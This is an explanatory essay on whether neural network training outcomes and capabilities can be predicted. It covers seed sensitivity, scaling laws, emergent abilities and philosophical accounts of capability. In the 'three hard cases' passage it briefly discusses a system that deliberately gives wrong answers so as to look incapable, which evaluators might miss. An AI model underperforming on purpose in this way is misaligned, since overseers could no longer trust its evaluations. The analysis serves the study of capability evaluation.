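In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training such changes matter. They trained a 20-layer network on the same collection of photographs, stopped at a chosen step, made a copy and slightly nudged the copy's weights. They trained both networks for the rest of the 25,000 steps, with the same data in the same order and every other source of randomness fixed. Without a nudge, the two networks came out identical, so any difference between them came from the nudge.

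The smallest of their main nudges was 0.01 per cent of the size of the starting weights. They then applied it to fewer and fewer weights. Even nudging a single weight at the start of training reliably led the twins to different solutions, though this was a smaller change than the hardware's arithmetic noise would cause.

They measured how far the twins had diverged in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights, treated as points in space. The second was the loss barrier, which shows whether two networks are in the same valley of the loss. To find it, the researchers mixed the weights of networks A and B in different proportions and checked how much worse the mixtures were than A and B themselves. The barrier is the highest value of

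L(α*A* + (1 − α)*B*) − αL(*A*) − (1 − α)L(*B*)

as α goes from 0 to 1. For the one-weight network, the point halfway between 1 and −1 is 0, where the loss is 1. The loss at both ends is 0, so the barrier is 1.

Since those two solutions compute the same thing, a barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. Similarly, in large networks, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. The third measure was therefore the barrier that remained after reordering one twin's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. Reordering didn't lower the barriers, and the researchers thought it unlikely, though possible, that a better matching method would.

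The fourth measure compared the twins' activity in the last block of layers before the output when both were given the same 1,000 inputs. Twins with higher barriers also had less similar activity, so the nudges seem to have produced networks that process photographs differently.

The sensitivity fell very quickly. A nudge 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at about step 125, led to much lower barriers than the same nudge at the start. Halfway through, only a nudge a tenth the size of the starting weights produced any barrier. Making the network wider and shallower made it more stable, as did raising the step size more slowly at the beginning, but doing both didn't remove the sensitivity at the start. In a simple chaotic system the gap between the twins would grow exponentially, and here it didn't, so the comparison with a butterfly changing the weather is rather loose.

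Summers and Dinneen had found that the influence of chance declined much more slowly. They trained networks identically at first, then introduced randomness. Even when they did so after 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the networks' final accuracy varied nearly as much as if the randomness had been there from the start. The two results are compatible because this experiment used continuing randomness instead of a single small change, and measured accuracy instead of barriers. Networks in the same valley can still answer individual questions differently. Chance at the very start of training probably determines the valley, but later chance still affects which photographs the network gets wrong.

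Developers often start from an already-trained network, and Kwok and colleagues found that this usually makes training more stable. When they took image networks from late in training on one collection of photographs and trained them further on another, nudges of up to 1 per cent produced almost no barrier. The results for language models were less consistent. On two of five tasks, a BERT pretrained for two million steps was less stable than versions pretrained for a tenth or a hundredth as many. OLMo-1B, an early relative of Olmo 3, also became less stable with more pretraining when the researchers trained it on mathematics problems. They did not nudge a large language model at the start of its pretraining, which would have meant paying for the whole run twice.

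### The border between success and failure

A training run can also fail outright, with the loss growing instead of shrinking. For a very simple loss such as *w*², anyone can calculate when this will happen. Each step multiplies *w* by 1 − 2η, where η is the step size, so *w* shrinks towards the solution if η is just below 1, such as 0.99, and grows without limit if η is above 1, such as 1.01.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this border for a network with 16 neurons in one hidden layer and 272 weights. He gave the two layers separate step sizes and trained the network once for each point on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 combinations, or nearly 17 million runs per picture. All the runs used the same starting weights and data. He then zoomed in on the border between successful and failed runs, doubling the magnification about 50 times.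 The border was a fractal, a shape that keeps showing more detail as it is magnified. New detail appeared over a more than ten-billion-fold range of magnification, until he reached the limits of the computer's precision.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looked for similar borders in the kind of transformer that chatbots use, reports that his borders had fractal dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2, so the most crinkled border came close to filling the region around it. In such a region, knowing that one pair of step sizes works is little help in predicting whether another pair will, even if the two differ only in the tenth decimal place.

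*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) describes how such borders can arise even with a single weight. Adding a ripple to a simple loss produces them once the ripple is strong enough that the loss is no longer bowl-shaped.

However, Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which parts of the border to examine, and he pointed out that some parts must be smooth. If the first layer hardly trains, the rest is ordinary linear regression, which follows a known formula. He also saw the fractal structure only at the border, though this is still relevant to developers because the best settings tend to be close to the border. But a failed run is easy to recognise from its loss, and the result doesn't show what different successful runs learn.

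### Different networks with the same score

These experiments don't settle whether chance has much effect on how capable a network is. Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* provides the best evidence that it often doesn't. He trained an image network 60,000 times on the same set of photographs, sorted into ten classes, and changed only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42 per cent on the test, and the best scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst, which looks like a real difference in quality.

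Jordan then split the test photographs into two halves. On the second half, the network that had done best on the first was no better than average, and the top quarter from the first were only 0.02 points better than average. He estimated that with unlimited photographs of the same kind, the networks' scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 on the actual test.

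The networks make about the same number of mistakes, but on different photographs. About 36.2 per cent of them got one photograph right, and 60.7 per cent got another right. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent would get both right, and the real figure was 21.83 per cent. If some networks had learned to recognise boats at night and others hadn't, each network would have tended to get such pictures right or wrong together. But only five of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test photographs departed from independence by two percentage points or more.

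In tasks with two possible answers, the size of this variation is predictable. Its variance is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test questions. A network with a 5 per cent error rate on a test of 10,000 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. The formula was very accurate on 511 two-answer versions of the photograph task.

Jordan also repeated the experiment of changing one weight, this time multiplying it by 1.001. After long training, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of the photographs, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with different seeds. So it was easy to predict how many photographs one of his networks would get wrong, but nobody could have predicted which ones.

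This is a good reply to anyone who argues that abilities are unpredictable simply because weights are sensitive. But it applies to networks after long training and to questions like those in the training data. The real differences between networks were about 16 times as large after four passes through the data as after 64. Large language models are trained on much of their data only once or a few times, so it isn't obvious which case they resemble.

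The reply also fails for unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on a larger collection of photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. The standard deviation of their real accuracy was 0.257 points on the sketches and 0.034 on ordinary photographs. A group of 50 of these networks would typically include two whose real accuracy on sketches differed by more than a point. That difference is still small, but it can be very large when a test separates a shortcut from the intended rule, as it was among the 100 copies of BERT. Jordan also found that some training is unstable. In his paraphrase experiment, the larger BERT's test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between seeds.

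People use language models for many things that don't resemble any test, so the cases where the reply fails matter for judging capability. A developer could measure the role of chance by repeating the training run with different seeds, as Jordan did, but can rarely afford to do this for the largest models. The developer usually has one network and doesn't know how typical it is.

### Whether anything can replace the run

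Sensitive dependence doesn't make training random. Anyone with the code, the data, the seed, and hardware that gives repeatable results can find out exactly which weights a training run will produce by running it. A prediction would be useful only if it took much less computation than the run itself.

Some processes have a shortcut. For example, the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 lets us find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to find the result is to go through essentially all the steps. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that machine learning depends on computationally irreducible processes. He concluded that people could know in advance what a system will be able to do only if they built it to have shortcuts, which would make it much less powerful.

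Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, a grid of cells produces a pattern row by row, and each cell follows one of two simple rules. He wanted a pattern that would survive for exactly 50 steps and then die out. His program switched the rule for one cell at random, kept the switch if the result was no worse, and repeated this until it succeeded. Different random choices led to different solutions, and most had no mechanism he could recognise, although a person could build a simple solution by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place. He compared the results to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around.

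This shows that very crude training can succeed by finding complicated solutions that nobody would have designed. Wolfram expected those solutions to be irreducible, because they look complicated and similar systems seem to be irreducible, but he didn't prove it for these systems or for neural networks. The networks that learned to add by combining angles are evidence against a sweeping version of his claim, since their weights looked just as unreadable until researchers found the method. Wolfram himself thinks every irreducible system contains "pockets" where shortcuts work, and he gives the smooth training curves of large networks as an example of regularity. He doubts only that such regularities will concern the things people want to know.

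Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, showed how to choose training data that make gradient descent act as a computer. A weight of 1 represents true, −1 false, and 0 a value not yet worked out. A few training examples carry out one logical operation on the weights, and a pass through all the data evaluates a whole logical circuit. With repeated passes, gradient descent can perform any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory.

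So even a simple question, such as whether the first weight will ever be positive, is as hard as any problem in a class called PSPACE. That class includes working out who can win from a given position in a version of chess on boards of any size, and most experts believe that no fast method can solve all such problems. But in one of the settings that the proof covers, the weights stay close to a single solution that is fairly easy to calculate, and the complexity that Chatziafratis and colleagues describe is in the small movements around it.

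Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any reasonably fast method can learn a task from examples, a suitable network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time can learn it almost as well. The network needs specially designed starting weights, which make its training imitate the other method. So nobody can rule out an ability just because a network learned by gradient descent. But real networks start from random weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn everything a specially designed one could.

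Abbe and Sandon also proved that some training must fail. Suppose each example is a string of zeros and ones, and the right answer depends on whether a secret set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. A computer can find the secret set quickly with ordinary algebra. But if gradient descent averages over all possible examples at each step, the average contains almost no information about which set it is, and a tiny amount of noise hides the little there is. For long strings, the network will do almost no better than guessing, whatever its starting weights, unless it trains for an astronomical number of steps. So people can sometimes work out in advance what a network won't learn.

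The hardness result for gradient descent concerns the worst case. If the experts are right about PSPACE, every fast method of prediction will fail on some training data, but perhaps only on data designed to defeat it. Chess on large boards is hard in the same sense, yet a beginner can tell who is winning when one side has an extra queen. Neither paper proves that ordinary training is unpredictable. That would require a result about ordinary text or photographs, random starting weights, and the abilities people care about instead of the value of a single weight.

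Developers who can't derive the outcome of a large training run can try to estimate it from smaller runs. This can work only for features of the network that depend little on chance and change with size in a regular way.

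## What can be predicted as models grow

A model's loss depends little on chance and changes with size in a regular way, so developers can forecast it from training runs that use a tiny fraction of the full run's compute. They would much rather forecast a larger model's capabilities, but they have done so with mixed success.

### A formula for the loss

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and described their final loss with one formula:

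L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The other five symbols are constants, which the researchers chose so that the formula fit their runs as closely as possible. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. People often call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained using these findings.

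Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later worked out the constants again. They belong to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the team's charts. Their version is

L(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of data, this gives 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, the last two terms fall to 0.160 and 0.153, and the loss is 2.13. The larger model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 8 tokens, compared with 13 for the smaller model. Training the larger model takes about 100 times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*.

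The table compares the new constants with the original ones.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss, 2024 constants | Loss, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 1.79 |

The original constants were off because the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, as the team later confirmed. The largest models in the experiments had a little over 16 billion weights, and the error makes little difference in that range. But for a model with a trillion weights, the original constants predict a loss of 1.79, which is lower than the new constants allow for any model.

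Even without such a mistake, forecasts get worse the further they reach. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's errors grew with the gap in computation between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. The formula is more reliable in its best-known use, dividing a budget between a bigger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per weight hardly changes with the budget if α and β are nearly equal. Researchers keep finding that they are, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the ratio at around 20 tokens per weight.

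### The season and the day

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that the loss of large models is predictable but their specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

The clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. A family of Google models that write programs improved very little as they grew a hundredfold. Then doubling the size, from 68 to 138 billion weights, raised the share of working programs from 6 to 13 per cent.

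A model's average performance can improve smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and a model of a certain size has an even chance of having each one, independently of the others. It will almost certainly have between 45 and 55 per cent of them, but nobody could predict which ones. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model can learn to do them with almost no visible effect on its loss.

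Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination has a bad effect on companies' behavior. Predictable loss makes a larger model a safer investment, so companies build it even though they can't predict what it will do. The team also pointed out that people can ask a language model any question. Even after training, its developers may not know about most of its abilities because nobody has yet typed in anything that would reveal them.

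### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known record of a company's forecasts for a leading model. OpenAI fitted the formula L(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where L is the loss and *C* is the computation used in training, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any results from it, the company forecast with high accuracy the final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of the training data.

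OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's ability to solve programming problems from a set called HumanEval, where a program either passes a problem's tests or fails them. To measure even very low success rates, OpenAI took many answers from each of its smaller models, which had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It then extended the trend in the average logarithm of those rates to GPT-4. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. Most were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

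This success is evidence against a sweeping version of premise 3, that nobody can reliably foresee what a network will learn. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. It therefore can't predict the abilities that small models never show, which are the ones that would most surprise a developer.

OpenAI conceded that some abilities "remain hard to predict", citing a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good one given the odds, and the tempting mistake is to judge it by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did much better, although the trend suggested it would do worse still.

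Exam results show how unevenly abilities can improve from one model to the next. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored around the 90th. On the writing section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, both scored 4 out of 6. OpenAI believed GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. It could forecast the loss for that phase well, but it published no advance forecasts for the exams.

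### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave sudden abilities their usual name, "emergent", in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it could not be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a 2022 paper, lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning began to help only at around 100 billion weights. The paper argues that such thresholds aren't fixed and that better data could lower them.

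A developer can misread why a model fails a test. In a test called Word in Context, for example, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion weights, without making that change, and it did better than chance.

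### Ten steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, its chance of credit is its accuracy on a single step raised to the power of ten.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
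|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a problem counts as solved only when all ten of its steps are right, raising accuracy on each step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60, which looks like a leap. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the score. On a test with 100 such problems, a model that gets 60 per cent of steps right would more likely than not score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

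Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the way answers are scored can make abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. They gave the GPT-3 family problems such as adding two four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the claims depended on one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. They also made simple image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough score. They concluded that some of the reported cases were mirages, but did not deny that large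 models can have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers had improved while the scores were still flat. They made the fair point that this improvement didn't let anyone predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

A smooth measure helps forecasters, and OpenAI's programming forecasts relied on one. But people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, and a small error in a per-step forecast becomes a larger error in a forecast of whole answers. If a forecaster expects a model to get 95 per cent of steps right and it gets 97 per cent, it solves 74 per cent of ten-step problems instead of the expected 60 per cent. On 100-step tasks, a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right completes fewer than 1 per cent, while one that gets 99 per cent right completes 37 per cent.

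*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that some smooth measures improve even when the ability being tested doesn't. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can earn a better score on such a measure by learning how often each option is correct, without learning anything about the questions. The paper also reports that some abilities appear only when a model's loss falls below a threshold, even on continuous measures.

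Forecasting the probability of the right answer isn't enough to predict a multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice results are so hard to predict. Suppose a small model gets a question right by giving the right option a probability of 0.30 and every other option at most 0.25. A larger model might give the right option 0.40 but one of the wrong options 0.45, and so get the question wrong despite giving the right option a higher probability than the small model did.

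### Successful runs and failed runs

Most of the evidence in this dispute came from a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in the random seed. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher with only one model at each size might see either a steady rise or low scores at several sizes and then a sudden high one, depending on the seeds.

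Suppose a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90. If the chance of success rises from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent over three model sizes, the average score rises evenly, from 27 to 45 to 63, but each individual model scores either 0 or 90.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether counting only exact answers had created the two groups. They measured each model's loss on its hardest digit, which is a continuous measure, and the models still formed two groups. This kind of jump is therefore not a mirage in Schaeffer's sense.

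There was also a real threshold. Models with only one layer, however wide, never managed the longer numbers. At three layers some runs suddenly became very successful, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Advocates of emergence seem to be right that a model needs a minimum size to learn some things, but it seems wrong to infer that minimum from the size at which a single run succeeded.

The team couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch hundreds of times, so they started with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different random seeds for each mixture.

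When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they didn't reply with one of the options. At 10 per cent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached that level with every seed at only 10 per cent. The smaller model's copies also formed two groups when measured by their loss on the MMLU answers, but only one when measured by their loss on the training text. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen no sign that the copies differed so much.

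The successes in this experiment were modest, since many of the better copies had learned little more than to answer in the right format. Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained 80 small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the real rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The bigger models usually did better, but a developer training only one would have faced a wider range of possible scores.

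### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out why some abilities appear suddenly. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

In one task, a model sees a string of numbers, then the same string again without its last number, and must supply that number. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. But models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for thousands of steps, then rose sharply between one saved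 copy and the next. Since probability is a continuous measure, a strict scoring rule can't explain the jump.

The jump came when the model learned which parts of the text to use. A transformer has many attention heads, which control how much it draws on each position in the text. Before the jump, two of the important heads drew on all positions about equally. Afterwards, one drew mainly on the preceding token and the other on the token to copy.

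The researchers then recorded the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. With these patterns and its own unchanged weights, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. They repeated this with three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out that if Mary and John went to the store and John gave someone a drink, he gave it to Mary. So the earlier copies had nearly everything they needed for these tasks, though an ordinary test would have shown that they couldn't do them.

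A puzzle like the one about a secret set of positions, which is hard to learn by gradient descent, helps show why this takes so long. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this odd-or-even puzzle that used strings of 16 zeros and ones. Each digit of the answer had its own secret set of positions. When each set had eight positions, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right positions, it learned the puzzle in under 1,000 steps. The hard part was finding the positions, and the arithmetic was easy once the network had them.

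This might one day help developers find abilities that a model is close to having. For now it doesn't help them forecast, because the researchers took the inserted patterns from a copy that already had the ability. The jumps are sharpest for single questions. The model became able to answer different questions of the same type at different times, so a test that averages over many questions would show a smoother rise.

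The largest of these models had only 1.5 billion weights, and the abilities were elementary. Zhao's language models also shared most of their starting weights, so the differences between them are only a rough guide to how much independent runs would differ. Baherwani and colleagues left open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Perhaps the leading models are so far past the threshold for most abilities that chance hardly matters, as with the repeated numbers at 410 million weights. Or perhaps there are some abilities that each new generation of models can only just learn, and which of these a model gets depends on chance. Companies can rarely afford the repeated runs that would settle this.

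### How often the trend for a task holds

Developers could try to avoid this dispute by checking which tasks follow a regular trend and forecasting only those. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other tasks, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy to be useful, or showed no trend.

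A task whose scores followed a clean trend in one study didn't always do so in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, moved up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. The text on which researchers measured the loss also mattered. For one reading task, switching that text from ordinary web text to computer code reversed which of two training collections seemed better.

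These results come from only two research projects, and some of the irregular tasks may be more predictable than they look. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models were too similar to one another, but they did show a trend in the other, which covered a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also noted that training neural networks used to be very difficult and became routine as people understood it better, and they thought the same could happen with forecasts. But a developer today has to show that a task follows a trend before relying on that trend, and this is hardest for an ability that no existing model has.

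### An index of many tests

Averages over many tests are easier to forecast. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. From then until mid-2026, the best score on the index rose in nearly a straight line, by about 14 points a year.

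For a while, this line would have forecast record scores very well. Record scores up to GPT-5 had been rising by about 14 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 would have predicted a best score of about 162 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

The models of late 2026 scored above the trend line. Another five months at the same rate would have brought the best score to about 168 in early November. In the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend with a score of 174. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 reached its score about five months earlier than the trend predicted. That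 isn't a huge miss, since Epoch AI's estimates for individual models are typically uncertain by about three points either way.

A forecaster in 2024 could have made a much larger mistake. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Models without such reasoning gained only about 6 points a year. The best of them scored 133 in September 2024, so a forecaster who extended their trend would have predicted about 143 by June 2026. That is almost 20 points too low, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

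The 1,000 imaginary skills had a predictable average because they were independent, so good and bad luck cancelled out. But a new training method can improve hundreds of real skills at once, and averaging doesn't cancel a shared error. The index also tracks progress over time rather than by model size, so extending it means assuming that companies will keep increasing their spending and improving their methods at the same pace.

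Even someone who had forecast Claude Fable 5.2's index score of 174 exactly would not have known which new tasks the model could do, because models with quite different strengths can have the same score.

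## What a system's true capability level could mean

If two models with quite different strengths can have the same score on an index, it isn't obvious that either has a true level of capability. Developers can only not know or be wrong about a model's level if it has one, just as a thermometer can only be wrong because the water has a temperature.

### Doing something and being able to do it

A sleeping pianist has the capability to play the piano, even though she isn't performing. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that people who test AI regularly confuse capability with performance. A language model's score on the same questions can change a lot when someone rewords the prompt or changes how the program picks each word, even though the weights stay the same.

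The main example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single judgement is weak evidence either way, since he may be right by luck or wrong because the light is bad. Even a long run of correct answers can mislead. Kevin may have seen these vases before and memorised the answers, or he may be calling any shabby vase a forgery in a batch where the forgeries happen to be shabby.

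*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar case in American hospitals. A tool from the company Epic was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate when Epic checked it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool had therefore partly been detecting that doctors suspected sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

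Philosophers have long proposed that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models, which may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense. On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as being directed at X.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a simple test for that last part. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, and a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second. An evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail these checks, and counts how many of the rest are right. If the model is reliably right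 under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn that this is weak evidence if only a few outputs pass the checks.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. It also says that a single failure shows little, since the question may have been ambiguous or the marking program may have misread the answer. This definition is easier to apply, but it implies that a system which can do a task but always refuses to do it lacks the capability.

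### Three hard cases

The conditional account easily handles the case of a student who knows algebra but leaves her exam paper blank. She didn't try to do the algebra, so the blank paper isn't evidence that she can't.

A harder case is a student who works out each answer and then deliberately writes down the next number up. Her answers change when the questions change, but not when the teacher merely rewords them. She passes both checks for whether she is trying, gets everything wrong, and so appears unable to add. Harding and Sharadin's full definition handles her case better than their test does, because "adding and then spoiling the answer" explains her answers better than "adding". But the evaluator has to think of that explanation. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests won't always be enough and that an evaluator may need to look inside the model.

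Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem only if the prompt begins with one peculiar phrase. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt as one of the conditions under which a model exercises a capability, so the model has this capability even if nobody ever finds the phrase. That seems right, and it means a developer may not know about a capability their model has. For example, GPT-3 could already do better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning before people learned to ask it to.

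But the account needs a limit on how much of the solution the prompt can supply. Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any procedure that turns a question into an input, so one strategy would be to solve the problem and put the solution in the prompt for the model to copy. The model would then be reliably right, and its answers would change with the questions. An evaluator could detect the copying by putting a wrong solution in the prompt and seeing whether the model repeated it. It is harder to say what a model can do when the prompt contains a detailed method or half of the solution.

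The third case is a model that could do a task only after further training. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and its weights, so further training produces a different model, and the original never had the capability. People likewise say that someone who has never studied Finnish can't speak it, although she could learn.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to consider what the model could do after further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can train it. In Betley's experiment, training on 6,000 examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour on a wide range of subjects. It makes sense to ask what a model could do after a stated amount of training on stated data, since with unlimited training even a network of random weights could do nearly everything. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of the model as largely a matter of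 convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators always hold fixed should count as part of it. Their account is compatible with asking about a larger system, such as a model together with its tools and a training budget.

### One success in a thousand

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a particular problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

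| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Whether a model that succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. If the problem is to prove a theorem, someone could run the model 3,000 times overnight and would probably get a correct proof. If the problem is to guess a password and the account locks after three mistakes, the chance of success is about 0.3 per cent.

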